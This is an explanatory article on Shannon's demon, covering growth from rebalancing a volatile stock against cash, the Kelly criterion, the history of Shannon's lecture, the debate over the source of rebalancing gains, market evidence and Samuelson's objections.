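# Shannon's demon: growth from volatility through rebalancing

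## What is Shannon's demon, and where does it come from?

Shannon's demon is an example from investment theory in which an investor earns steady growth from a stock whose price doesn't grow in the long run. She keeps half of her money in the stock and half in cash, and after every price move she rebalances, trading to restore that split. Claude Shannon (1916–2001), the American mathematician who founded information theory, presented the idea in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) but never published it.

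### One rise and one fall

Each round, the stock either doubles or halves with equal probability, regardless of its earlier moves. Cash earns no interest, and trading costs nothing.

An investor starts with 100 units of money, 50 in stock and 50 in cash. The stock doubles, so she has 100 in stock and 50 in cash. She sells 25 units' worth of stock to restore the even split, which leaves 75 on each side. Then the stock halves, returning to its original price. Her stock is now worth 37.5, and with the 75 in cash she has 112.5 in total. She buys 18.75 units' worth of stock to restore the split before the next round.

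| | Stock only | Half stock, half cash, never traded | Half stock, half cash, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After the rise | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| After the fall | 100 | 100 | 112.5 |

The middle column shows buy-and-hold, which starts from the same split, involves no further trading, and ends at its starting value. The order of the moves doesn't change the rebalancing investor's final balance. If the fall comes first, she drops to 75, and the rise then takes her to 112.5.

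A growth factor is wealth after a round divided by wealth before it. The rebalancing investor has a growth factor of 1.5 when the stock doubles and 0.75 when it halves; someone who owns only the stock has factors of 2 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean is the probability-weighted average of these factors, and it determines expected wealth. It is 1.125 for the rebalancer and 1.25 for the stock, so owning only the stock gives higher expected wealth. The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would produce the same wealth as a typical long run. Since a typical long run has about as many rises as falls, the geometric mean is √(1.5 × 0.75) ≈ 1.061 for the rebalancer and √(2 × 0.5) = 1 for the stock. The growth rate is the expected logarithm of the growth factor, which equals the logarithm of the geometric mean. It is zero for the stock and about 0.059 for the rebalancer, which matches the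 5.9% a period that Garivaltis (2018) gives for this example in *Multilinear Superhedging of Lookback Options*.

After twenty rounds, the expected wealth of someone who owns only the stock is about 87 times the starting stake, compared with about 10.5 times for the rebalancer. But in the median outcome, ten rises and ten falls, the stockholder ends with her original stake and the rebalancer with about 3.2 times hers. Most of the stockholder's expected wealth comes from a small number of paths with far more rises than falls.

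### The Kelly criterion

John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, worked out a rule for gamblers that makes half and half the best split for this stock. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the public hears them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire makes no errors, the gambler stakes everything and doubles his capital each time.

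Suppose instead that the wire is noisy, right with probability q and wrong with probability p. Staking everything on each bet still maximises the gambler's expected capital, but a single wrong tip loses him everything, and if he plays for ever a wrong tip is certain. Suppose he stakes a fixed fraction ℓ of his capital each time. After W wins and L losses, his capital has been multiplied by (1 + ℓ)^W (1 − ℓ)^L, and over many bets his growth rate per bet approaches q log(1 + ℓ) + p log(1 − ℓ). This is largest when ℓ = q − p. If the wire is right 60% of the time, he should stake a fifth of his capital, which then grows by about 2% a bet. In base-two logarithms, the maximum growth rate is 1 + p log p + q log q. Kelly's aim was to show that this equals the rate at which the noisy wire transmits information, as given by Shannon's formula, and the betting advice was a by-product.

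The Kelly criterion is the general rule of staking the share of wealth that maximises the growth rate. Kelly argued that in a game with no end, a gambler who follows it will, with probability one, get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fraction, and stay ahead. His result covers only rivals who also bet in fixed proportions. According to Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Leo Breiman extended it in 1961 to any "essentially different" strategy.

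Kelly used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He rejected interpreting this as log utility, which means valuing wealth by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings should instead maximise his expected winnings on each bet. Whether investors should want the highest growth rate is a separate question, and the economist Paul Samuelson thought the case for it was unsound.

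Kelly named two conditions for carrying his theory over to other economic settings: the investor must be able to reinvest profits, and to vary the amount placed in each category. Shannon's stock meets both. Let f be the share of wealth in the stock. A rise multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a fall multiplies it by 1 − f/2, so the growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − f/2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + f) = 1/(2 − f), so f = ½. This is a maximum because both logarithms are concave in f. Thorp's general formula gives the same result. For a bet that wins b per unit staked with probability p and loses a with probability q, the best fraction is m/(ab), where m = bp − aq is the expected gain. Here b = 1, a = ½ and m = ¼, so the best fraction is ½.

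If an investor keeps a fraction f of her wealth in the stock, one rise and one fall together multiply her wealth by (1 + f)(1 − f/2). This factor is 1.125 when f is one half, about 1.094 when it is one quarter or three quarters, and exactly 1 when it is zero or one. An investor with three quarters of her money in the stock has three times the exposure of one with a quarter in it, but the same long-run growth. If she borrows to hold more than her whole wealth in the stock, the growth rate turns negative.

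Thorp finds a curve of the same shape for a coin that favours the player 53% of the time. The best stake is 6% of the player's money, growth falls to zero at just under 12%, and larger stakes shrink the player's money towards nothing. Someone who owns only Shannon's stock is exactly at the zero-growth point. By Thorp's theorem for coin bets, wealth at that point swings widely, at times falling arbitrarily close to zero and at times rising above any given sum. The stock therefore "goes nowhere" only in the sense that it has no trend, since its price does not stay near where it started.

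This example illustrates Kelly's claim about getting ahead and staying ahead. The rebalancer is ahead of the stockholder unless the stock rises in more than about 58.5% of the rounds. Her chance of being ahead is about 75% after twenty rounds and about 96% after a hundred.

### The lecture at MIT

The fullest description of the talk is in *Inside Information*, a chapter of Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of Shannon, *A Mind at Play*. So many people came that Shannon had to move to the university's largest lecture hall, and some still had to stand. The first questioner asked whether he used the theory in his own investing. "Nah, the commissions would kill you," he replied. The scheme requires a trade after every price move, and brokers at the time charged heavily for each one.

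It is not clear when Shannon gave this lecture, or whether he gave it only once. In an interview quoted in *Inside Information*, he placed it "some twenty years ago" and mentioned having been in Brighton the previous year. In *Claude Elwood Shannon* (2002), a set of memoirs by Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, Solomon Golomb dates the Brighton meeting to 1985, which would put the lecture at about 1966. But Elwyn Berlekamp, in the same memoirs, says Shannon gave several talks on the subject in the late 1960s and 1970s. Tune's university lecture notes, *Information Theory and the Stock Market* (2013), mention a single MIT lecture in the 1960s. The famous evening may have been one of a series, but that is a guess.

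Accounts also differ on how the stock's price behaves. In *Inside Information*, the stock is declining. Tune says Shannon modelled prices as a geometric Wiener process, a continuous random walk in the logarithm of the price. *Super-Replication of the Best Pairs Trade in Hindsight* (Garivaltis, 2019) describes a stock that either doubles or halves, and cites William Poundstone's book about the Kelly criterion as its source.

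These versions are more similar than they look. When a coin toss doubles or halves a stock's price, the logarithm of the price follows a random walk in discrete jumps, and Garivaltis easily converts the example to continuous time. (He uses two independent trendless stocks instead of a stock and cash, and gets growth of 12% per unit of time.) The scheme can also work with a declining stock, if the decline is mild enough. For example, a stock that either doubles or drops to 45% of its price loses 10% over one rise and one fall, but an investor who keeps half in the stock and half in cash gains 8.75%.

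Shannon said that he had outlined the mathematics in the talk "but never published it", and was amused that people still asked him about it decades later. In the memoirs by Golomb and colleagues, Berlekamp recalls that financial professionals showed little enthusiasm for the work. Shannon's colleague Robert Fano developed some of it further but did not publish either.

### Thorp and the use of Kelly's rule

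Edward Thorp put Kelly's paper to practical use well before the lecture. Thorp, a young mathematician, came to Shannon's office in November 1960. He had worked out how to beat blackjack by counting cards and needed a member of the National Academy of Sciences to submit his paper on the method. Shannon was the only mathematician at MIT who qualified. The two later built a computer the size of a cigarette pack to predict roulette. *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) gives a first-hand account of the project. When they considered how much to bet, Shannon suggested that Thorp read Kelly's paper.

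Thorp adopted the rule for blackjack and roulette, and later for sports betting and the stock market. In an even-money game, the rule is to stake a share of your bankroll equal to your edge. A player with a 50.5% chance of winning the next hand stakes 1%, and Garivaltis calculates that he would need about 14,400 such hands to double his money. Thorp shared the rule with other gamblers in the first edition of *Beat the Dealer* (1962), his book on blackjack. He writes in the 2006 chapter that it helped him place about $80 billion of bets in the securities markets over thirty years. His first hedge fund, Princeton-Newport, returned 15.1% a year after fees for 19 years, according to American Scientist (2005).

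None of this counts as a success for the demon, because Thorp looked for mispriced securities and used Kelly's rule to decide how much to put into each. Thorp left MIT in June 1961, about five years before the lecture if Shannon's recollection is right. His memoir of his work with Shannon covers Kelly's paper, the juggling and the unicycle, but doesn't mention a stock that doubles or halves.

### Poundstone and the name

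Most people who know the example know it from Poundstone's *Fortune's Formula* (2005), a popular history of the Kelly criterion that takes its title from a phrase Thorp coined for a 1961 paper on blackjack. Even specialists such as Garivaltis cite the book for Shannon's lecture, because Shannon left no paper on it. The reviewer in *American Scientist* judged most of the book's sources reliable, but wondered how much of the material on scams and mob connections was literary licence.

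Garivaltis credits Poundstone only with using the name "Shannon's Demon", and Poundstone may or may not have been the first to use it. In 1998, the textbook writer David Luenberger used the term "volatility pumping" for choosing volatile assets and rebalancing them to raise the growth rate. Volatility here is the standard deviation of returns.

The name alludes to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a vessel of air divided in two, with a tiny being guarding a small hole in the partition. In the passage that the physicist Charles Bennett quotes, the being lets only the faster molecules through from one side to the other, so one half grows hot and the other cold "without expenditure of work", contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. Shannon's investor likewise seems to get something orderly out of random motion without putting anything in. The likeness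 is only partial, because Maxwell's being has to see each molecule coming, while the investor trades after the price has moved and follows the same rule whichever way it went. She also breaks no law, since a stock with an arithmetic mean of 1.25 is a favourable bet to begin with.

### How Shannon actually made his money

The packed lecture hall helped start a legend that Shannon had grown rich by using mathematics to beat the stock market. He did grow rich, but he described himself and his wife Betty, who first drew the family into investing and managed its finances, as "fundamentalists, not technicians". He called price charts "a very noisy reproduction of the important data" and focused on a company's people and product. He thought it easier to pick firms that would succeed than to predict price swings over weeks or months, although his own scheme depends on such swings.

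Most of Shannon's wealth was in three stocks, Teledyne, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard, according to *Inside Information*. He had invested early, in part through friends. He knew Henry Singleton, the founder of Teledyne, from college, and invested because "I had a good opinion of him." He sometimes traded, and Thorp remembers finding "2^11 = 2048" on the blackboard in Shannon's study while Shannon was buying newly floated shares in a rising market and doubling his money every month. But he kept his large holdings. His daughter Peggy said that her parents "used common sense and connections and had good luck".

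Shannon kept his shares, which is the opposite of rebalancing. He held Teledyne for twenty-five years, during which it returned 27% a year, compounded, enough to multiply a stake by nearly 400. An investor who split her money equally between Teledyne and idle cash, and restored the split every year, would have sold shares as the price rose. If the stock had climbed at a steady 27% a year, she would have finished with about 24 times her stake.

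## Why does rebalancing produce growth, and when does it beat holding?

Shannon's stock has an arithmetic mean return of +25% a round but a geometric mean return of zero. The CFA Institute uses the same coin flip to explain volatility drag, the gap between an asset's arithmetic and geometric mean returns. For this stock, the drag cancels the whole 25%. The rebalancing investor's wealth grows because she gets half of the stock's arithmetic mean return but less than half of its drag.

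### Half the return for a quarter of the drag

The trade-off is easiest to see when the price moves continuously. Let the stock have volatility σ, so that its drag is σ²/2. If it has no growth, its arithmetic mean return must also be σ²/2. An investor who keeps a share π of her wealth in the stock, and the rest in cash that pays no interest, earns a mean return of πσ²/2. Her portfolio's volatility is πσ, so her drag is π²σ²/2. Her growth rate is the difference:

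g = πσ²/2 − π²σ²/2 = π(1 − π)σ²/2.

An investor who keeps half her money in the stock gets half its mean return and a quarter of its volatility drag, so her growth rate is σ²/8. No other share gives a higher growth rate, and growth is zero if she holds no stock (π = 0) or only stock (π = 1).

*Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019) matches this version to Shannon's coin toss by setting σ to ln 2, about 0.69. The stock then has a mean return of 24% a period, and the half-and-half portfolio grows by 6%, close to the 5.9% of the original. Few real assets are that volatile. At 16% a year, a plausible volatility for a broad share index, σ²/8 is only about 0.3% a year. Such an index would take 19 years to accumulate as much variance as Shannon's stock has in one round.

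### Do the trades themselves make money?

Robert Fernholz and Brian Shay attributed the growth to the trading in a 1982 paper. The investor buys when the price falls and sells when it rises, so the fluctuations bring "a constant accrual of revenues to the portfolio". Luenberger agreed that an investor who rebalances automatically buys low and sells high. His lesson for investors, quoted by the Society of Actuaries (2020), was that "volatility is opportunity."

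Willenbrock (2011), in *Diversification Return, Portfolio Rebalancing, and the Commodity Return Puzzle*, gives an example with two assets. One rises 25% and then falls 20%, while the other falls 20% and then rises 25%, so both end where they began. An investor who holds equal amounts of the two and never trades gains nothing. If she restores the even split after the first period, she gains 5.06%. Both portfolios are diversified but only the rebalanced one grows, so Willenbrock concludes that the extra return requires diversification but comes from rebalancing.

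Cuthbertson, Hayley and colleagues (2016) argue in *What Does Rebalancing Really Achieve?* that rebalancing raises growth only by keeping the portfolio diversified, which lowers its volatility and so its volatility drag. They reject the idea that the gain comes from selling assets after they rise. Such a sale is profitable only if the asset then does worse than whatever the investor buys instead. If prices follow a random walk, a past rise carries no information about the next move, so that outcome is no more likely than the opposite.

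They tested this by simulating portfolios of 2 to 100 assets with independent monthly returns, averaging 10% a year with 20% volatility. One version restored equal weights every month and the other never traded, and each ran for 100 years, 10,000 times. For any given number of assets, the untraded version had higher variance and grew more slowly because past winners came to dominate it. But when the researchers plotted growth against variance, both versions fell on the same line, so portfolios with equal variance grew at the same rate whether or not they were rebalanced.

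Results from a second set of simulations, with two assets and 101 different starting splits, also fell on that line. When one asset began with 86% or more of the money, not rebalancing lowered the portfolio's variance, because drift tended to even out the split. The simulated assets had no reversals to exploit, so the simulations can't show that rebalancing trades never make money. But they do count against Fernholz and Shay's claim, which was about random walks.

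The growth of an untraded portfolio is further evidence. In Shannon's example, the buy-and-hold investor has the same expected log growth as the rebalancer in the first round, since neither has traded yet. Over two rounds her total is 0.112 against the rebalancer's 0.118. In the continuous version, her expected wealth in logarithms is E ln((1 + e^X)/2), where X is normal with variance σ²t. Expanding this gives

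X/2 + X²/8 − X⁴/192 + …

and the average of X⁴ is 3σ⁴t². Her growth rate over a short horizon t is therefore about σ²/8 − σ⁴t/64. (Cuthbertson and colleagues print the last term as σ⁴t/192, having dropped the factor of three.) At 16% volatility over ten years, that is 0.31% a year for the holder against 0.32% for the rebalancer.

The two camps are partly discussing different quantities that both equal σ²/8. One is the rebalancer's lead over the holder, per unit of time, if the stock ends where it started. The other is the rebalancer's expected growth rate, averaged over all final prices. Willenbrock's example fixes the final prices at their starting values, so it leaves out the cases where the assets end far apart, which are the ones where the holder does well.

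For a random walk, Cuthbertson and colleagues make the stronger argument, but lower volatility doesn't fully explain the advantage of rebalancing when one of the assets is cash. After two falls in Shannon's example, the holder has only 20% of her wealth in the stock. Her portfolio is less volatile than the rebalancer's but still grows more slowly, because she has given up too much of the mean return. After two rises she has 80% in the stock, and the extra volatility drag outweighs the extra mean return. Without rebalancing, the portfolio drifts over a very long run towards all stock or all cash, and its growth rate falls to zero.

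### What holds on every price path

Some of the mathematics doesn't require prices to follow a random walk. Campbell and Wong (2025), in *A Mathematical Study of the Excess Growth Rate*, start from the identity that a portfolio's log return equals the weighted average of its assets' log returns plus a remainder, the excess growth rate, which is never negative. In Shannon's example the remainder is 0.059 in every round, because a rise gives ln 1.5 − ½ ln 2 and a fall gives ln 0.75 − ½ ln 0.5, which are equal. So if the stock's price has been multiplied by S after n rounds, the rebalancer's wealth has been multiplied by √S × 1.061ⁿ.

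Excess growth is only one part of a portfolio's growth, so maximizing it doesn't necessarily maximize the total. Campbell and Wong show that, for a known set of returns, the portfolio with the most excess growth holds only the best and worst performers, while the portfolio that earns the most holds only the best.

*Universal portfolios in continuous time* (Han and Schied, 2025) proves a related theorem for continuous price paths, without assuming anything about probabilities. A portfolio rebalanced to constant weights always does at least as well as the weighted geometric mean of its assets. For half stock and half cash, that mean is √S, and the rebalanced portfolio beats it by a factor of e^(σ²t/8).

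The buy-and-hold investor also beats the benchmark. This investor ends with (1 + S)/2, the arithmetic mean of the same two assets, which is never below their geometric mean. Whether rebalancing beats holding depends on where the stock ends up.

### Trends and reversals

Two rounds are enough to show the pattern. Each investor starts with 1 unit, half in the stock.

| Moves | Probability | Rebalanced | Buy-and-hold |
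|---|---|---|---|
| Two rises | ¼ | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| One of each | ½ | 1.125 | 1 |
| Two falls | ¼ | 0.5625 | 0.625 |

Over two moves, rebalancing beats holding when the second move reverses the first and trails it when both go in the same direction. If the stock doubles twice, the rebalancer sells some before the second rise, and if it halves twice, she buys more before the second fall.

Suppose the second move reverses the first with probability r. Rebalancing then gives higher expected wealth than holding only if r is above 5/9. For expected log growth, the threshold is lower, about 0.47, because the rebalancer's expected log growth doesn't depend on r, while the holder's rises as r falls and streaks become more likely.

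Pal and Wong (2016), in *Energy, Entropy, and Arbitrage*, make a similar point by reordering the moves. Three falls followed by three rises multiply the rebalancer's wealth by 1.125³, as three alternating pairs do. Reversals therefore don't have to come quickly, and nobody has to predict them. The rebalancer's growth depends on how many rises and falls eventually pair up. A long trend leaves many moves unpaired, and the holder does better than the rebalancer on those moves.

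When tosses are independent, pairs of one rise and one fall accumulate faster than unpaired moves. After twenty rounds, the rebalancer is ahead of the holder if the stock has risen 8 to 12 times, which happens with a probability of about 74%. After a hundred rounds, the rebalancer is ahead if the stock has risen 41 to 59 times, and the probability is about 94%.

At realistic volatilities, the rebalancer's odds of beating the holder improve far more slowly. Cuthbertson and colleagues simulated a stock with 10% annual volatility and found the rebalancer ahead in fewer than 70% of runs at horizons of up to a century. She needed several thousand years to be almost certain of being ahead. It takes this long because a century at 10% volatility contains only about as much variance as two rounds of Shannon's stock. After a century, her lead can't exceed about 13%, while the holder's lead has no upper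 limit.

### Would the commissions kill you?

With Shannon's stock, rebalancing would produce growth even if commissions were very high. In each round the rebalancer trades a sixth of her wealth: 25 units out of 150 after a rise, or 12.5 out of 75 after a fall. If trading costs a fraction c of the value traded, her typical growth factor drops from 1.061 to about 1.061 × (1 − c/6), which stays above 1 until c reaches about 34%.

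For an ordinary stock, his remark is much closer to true. At 16% volatility, an investor who restores an even split every day trades about 0.2% of her wealth on an average day, which adds up to about half her wealth over a year. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed minimum commissions until 1975. If each trade cost 1% of its value, daily rebalancing would cost her about 0.5% of her wealth a year, more than the 0.3% she stood to gain from it.

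She could cut this cost by trading less often. Turnover grows with the square root of the number of trades, so monthly rebalancing would cost about 0.11% a year and annual rebalancing about 0.03%, with almost no loss of expected growth. More volatile assets would also leave her with more after costs, because the gain from rebalancing rises with σ² and the cost only with σ. This is why the toy example still gains from rebalancing at commissions that would wipe out the gain on a real index.

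But these figures compare the cost with σ²/8, and buy-and-hold earns most of that without trading. Over ten years at 16% volatility, rebalancing adds about 0.01% a year to expected growth compared with holding. Even one trade a year at a 1% commission costs three times as much. An investor might reasonably pay that to keep her risk steady, but she shouldn't expect the extra growth to cover the cost unless prices tend to reverse.

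### Evidence from real markets

The evidence for rebalancing is weak when the choice is between a share index and something safe, as it is for most savers. In *Is Rebalancing Bad for Your Wealth?*, Forsyth (2024) built 100,000 ten-year histories from random blocks of inflation-adjusted monthly US returns from 1926 to 2023. Each simulated investor began with 1,000 dollars, half in shares and half in Treasury bills.

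| Wealth after ten years | Rebalanced yearly | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 5% | 768 | 764 |
| Median | 1,487 | 1,501 |
| 95th percentile | 2,438 | 2,970 |

Buy-and-hold finished ahead on about 55% of the paths. Forsyth attributes this to rebalancing winning only if the index ends between roughly 0.5 and 1.75 times its starting value, while the median in his fitted model was about 1.9 times. Shares outgrew bills, which favours holding even if returns show no momentum from month to month. Holding was also riskier, because the typical buy-and-hold portfolio had drifted to 66% shares by the end. Forsyth left out taxes, which would further hurt rebalancing because selling winners realises taxable gains.

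Willenbrock gives an example from a decade more favourable to rebalancing. From 2000 to 2009, a portfolio split equally between the S&P 500 index of US shares and long-dated Treasury bonds, and rebalanced yearly, returned 4.44% a year. He attributes 1.12 percentage points of this to rebalancing, measured against the average growth of the two assets. His yearly figures imply that the same portfolio, left alone, would have returned about 4.1% a year. Rebalancing therefore beat holding by about a third of a percentage point a year, in a decade when shares fell sharply twice and recovered in between.

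Pairs of currencies have no obvious reason to drift apart for decades, so they should suit rebalancing better. Witte (2015), in *Volatility Harvesting*, calculated that keeping an even split between two assets with equal mean returns, equal volatility σ and correlation ρ adds σ²(1 − ρ)/4 to the growth rate of either alone. He then tested daily rebalancing on major currencies against the dollar from 2000 to 2015, and it beat the untraded portfolio in 30 of 36 pairings. Because the pairings share currencies and cover a single period, this is weaker evidence than 36 independent tests would provide. For many pairings, Witte found that the potential profit was about as large as the trading costs, though he thought a net gain of 0.1% to 0.2% a year was feasible for some. He describes the strategy as a bet on market dynamics, "not an arbitrage".

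Individual stocks are more volatile and less correlated, which should favour rebalancing, but the results are mixed. Cuthbertson, Hayley and colleagues (2015) review several studies in *Diversification Returns, Rebalancing Returns and Volatility Pumping*, an earlier version of their paper. Plyakha, Uppal and Vilkov drew random sets of 100 stocks from the S&P 500 between 1967 and 2009 and found that rebalanced equal-weight portfolios outperformed. They attributed part of the gain to reversals in stock prices. DeMiguel and colleagues, working mostly with US data from 1963 to 2004, found that portfolios that started with equal weights did about as well when left alone as when rebalanced monthly.

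Recent results are also mixed. *Functionally Generated Portfolios Under Stochastic Transaction Costs* (2025) tests portfolios of small US companies from 1994 to 2024, with weights set by a fixed formula and infrequent rebalancing. After costs, they beat an index weighted by company size by 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points a year. Such portfolios usually hold more of the smaller companies than the index does, so some of the margin may be a reward for owning those. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) has a comparison closer to Shannon's, using 476 assets from 2021 to 2025 and restoring almost equal weights every month. At costs of 0.1% to 0.3% of the value traded, rebalancing did worse than buying equal amounts and holding them.

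### When the best split is unknown

We can work out that half and half is the best split for Shannon's stock because we know its odds. Real investors have to guess at means and volatilities. In 1991 Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, proposed a way around this called the universal portfolio. It works as if an investor divided her money among many managers, each of whom keeps rebalancing to a different fixed split, and never moved money between them. The money held by the manager with the best split eventually outgrows the rest, and the total then grows at nearly the same rate.

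Cover writes in *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory* that the universal portfolio matches the best constant split in hindsight "to first order in the exponent". This means their growth rates converge, although the universal portfolio may always have less money. Han and Schied proved that in continuous time, too, its value is exactly the average value of all the constant-split portfolios.

In Shannon's example, an investor who spreads her money evenly over every split from all cash to all stock has 2.3 times her original stake after ten rises and ten falls. Someone who knew to choose the best split, half and half, has 3.2 times. After fifty rises and fifty falls, the multiples are about 135 and 361. The first investor is further behind in money, but her average growth rate has risen from 4.2% to 4.9% a round, closer to the 5.9% of the best split.

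## Is long-run growth the right thing to maximise?

The longer Shannon's game runs, the more an investor's choice of strategy depends on her goal. After 100 rounds, the two strategies compare as follows, with wealth as a multiple of the original stake.

| After 100 rounds | Stock only | Half stock, half cash, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wealth | 4.9 billion | 130,000 |
| Median wealth | 1 | 361 |
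| Chance of finishing ahead of the other | 4% | 96% |

In Shannon's example, an investor gets the highest long-run growth rate by keeping half her money in cash, even though her expected wealth would be highest if she held only the stock.

More than half of the stock's mean comes from runs in which it rises 80 or more times, and the chance of such a run is only about one in 1.8 billion. With 80 rises and 20 falls, the stockholder has about a billion billion times her stake, which is three million times what the rebalancer has.

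Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that something similar happens in long-run growth problems generally. (This is Larry Samuelson, not Paul.) Luckier runs bring more wealth but are less likely, and over a long horizon the runs that best balance the two contribute most to mean wealth. For Shannon's stock, these are runs in which the price rises 80% of the time. The logarithm of the price then grows by 0.416 per round, while the logarithm of the probability of such a run falls by 0.193. The difference, 0.223, is the logarithm of 1.25, the stock's arithmetic mean growth factor per round.

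The rebalancer's mean is unrepresentative too, because it comes mostly from runs with about 67 rises. The chance of 67 or more rises is about one in 2,300.

### The theorems in favour of growth

*Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman's 1961 extension of Kelly's result, considers a gambler who faces the same favourable bets repeatedly. As the gambler's target level of wealth grows, the Kelly criterion gives the shortest expected time to reach it. No other strategy can be faster on average by more than a fixed number of rounds, however large the target.

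In Shannon's example, the rebalancer takes about 120 rounds on average to multiply her stake by 1,024. To do the same, the stockholder needs ten more rises than falls. She will get there with probability one, but her expected waiting time is infinite.

Breiman also showed that the ratio of any other gambler's wealth to the Kelly gambler's almost surely converges to a limit whose expected value is at most one. If the other gambler's shortfalls in expected log growth add up without bound, the limit is zero.

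These theorems don't establish how soon the advantage will appear. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be "quite long" for risky investments, such as many business ventures. The Kelly criterion is also not exactly right for every goal. Breiman began his paper by noting that the right bet "depends, of course, on what our goal utility is". He worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a given sum within a fixed number of coin tosses, where the best stake depends on the gambler's distance from the target and the tosses left. He thought the Kelly criterion was a good approximation even there.

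### Beating another investor

Robert Bell and Thomas Cover found an argument for the Kelly criterion that doesn't depend on a long run. In their game, one investor chooses a portfolio to maximise the expected ratio of her wealth to her opponent's, and the opponent chooses one to minimise it. Both should use the Kelly criterion, even for a single round. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* proves the same for continuous trading over any length of time.

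In Shannon's example, if the rebalancer's opponent holds only the stock, the opponent's wealth divided by the rebalancer's is 4/3 after a rise and 2/3 after a fall, which averages 1. The average is also 1 for any other split between stock and cash. The rebalancer's wealth divided by the stockholder's averages 1.125 after one round and about 130,000 after a hundred. The larger average depends on unlikely runs with about 67 falls, and the median ratio after a hundred rounds is 361.

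Bell and Cover also considered investors who only want to finish ahead of an opponent. Their result needs an odd extra step, in which each investor may first exchange her stake for a random one with the same mean. If the Kelly investor draws her new stake uniformly from between zero and twice the original, no opponent has a better than even chance of beating her.

Without that step, an opponent can do better. Suppose she puts 52% of her money in Shannon's stock in the first round. If it rises, she is slightly ahead, and she copies the rebalancer from then on. If it falls, she puts 56% in the stock for the second round, and a rise then puts her ahead. After two rounds, she leads in three of the four cases and is about 5% behind in the other.

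Bell and Cover's theorems concern relative wealth. They matter a great deal to a fund manager paid according to her ranking, but much less to someone saving for retirement, who has to live on the money itself.

### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson accepted that a Kelly investor would almost certainly end up richer than he would, but he didn't think this was a reason to invest the same way. His 1979 paper *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, written in words of one syllable, opens by admitting that such an investor "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

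He had made the argument in 1971, in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*. A strategy can be "virtually certain" to leave an investor with more wealth, and so more utility, without giving her the highest expected utility, because the rare runs in which it falls behind may matter enough to her to outweigh all the others. His counterexample was an investor whose utility is a power of wealth. Maximising the geometric mean is never the best strategy for her, or even a good approximation to it, however many rounds she plays.

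Late in life, Samuelson made the same point in letters to William Ziemba, a finance professor who favoured the Kelly criterion. Ziemba's *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) describes three investors Samuelson invented, Tom, Dick and Harriet. Each divides their money between cash and a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price. Tom values wealth by its square root and puts all his money in the stock. Dick has log utility and puts in half. Harriet's utility is −1/w, where w is her wealth, and she puts in two ninths.

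The table gives the corresponding results for Shannon's stock. Each value is the guaranteed multiple of the original stake that the investor would accept in place of 100 rounds.

| Utility | Best share in stock | Value of 100 rounds at that share | Value of 100 rounds at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| √w (Tom) | 100% | 130,000 | 7,200 |
| log w (Dick) | 50% | 361 | 361 |
| −1/w (Harriet) | 24% | 18 | 1 |

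Tom knows the rebalancer will probably finish ahead of him, but he would still lose by switching, and the loss grows by about 3% each round. Harriet considers the half-and-half portfolio no better than cash, even though its median wealth grows by 6.1% a round. Playing more rounds doesn't change either investor's preference.

Eden and colleagues describe such investors as behaving like Kelly investors who have the wrong odds. If Shannon's stock rose with probability q, the Kelly share would be 3q − 1. Tom invests as if q were two thirds, and Harriet as if it were about 41%. Log utility is the special case in which the investor uses the true odds.

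Harriet is harder to dismiss than Tom, because she is only more cautious than Kelly, while Tom gives up a near-certain fortune for the sake of very unlikely runs. Samuelson thought that her utility fitted market data better than the logarithm did. He also considered investors for whom there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. No fixed split is optimal for them, and their best strategy is usually riskier than Kelly when they are poor and safer when they are rich.

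### Wealth or rate of growth?

Ziemba conceded that Samuelson's points were "theoretically correct", but replied that nobody had claimed the Kelly criterion would maximise every utility function and that it was still valuable in practice. He illustrated its appeal and its danger by simulating a series of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, 1,000 times. Starting with $1,000, the Kelly bettor had a median final wealth of $17,269 and made more than 100 times the starting sum in 166 runs, but ended the worst run with $18. Someone who staked half as much each time had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145.

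Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, traced the disagreement to what the investor's utility depends on. If it depends on her final wealth, Samuelson is right that the Kelly criterion doesn't become optimal as the game gets longer. If it depends on the rate of growth she achieves, the Kelly criterion is optimal in the limit, because her achieved rate converges to the expected one.

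Both halves of Markowitz's answer are theorems, but no theorem settles which one an investor should care about. Caring only about the growth rate has strange consequences over long periods. Growth of 5.9% a round is barely different from 5.8%, yet after 1,000 rounds it leaves an investor with more than twice as much money. Samuelson called the average compound return an arbitrary criterion, and his argument seems the stronger one because people spend wealth, not growth rates.

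### Does repeating the bet change the goal?

In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Abram Demski argues that if maximising expected wealth makes sense for one bet, it also makes sense for many. This contradicts a common defence of Kelly, that the goal makes sense only for a single bet. When bets are independent, the expected value of the product of their growth factors is the product of the expected values, so someone who wants the highest expected wealth after 100 rounds should maximise it in every round. If the result seems mad, Demski argues, the fault lies in valuing money linearly, which is already a mistake in the first bet.

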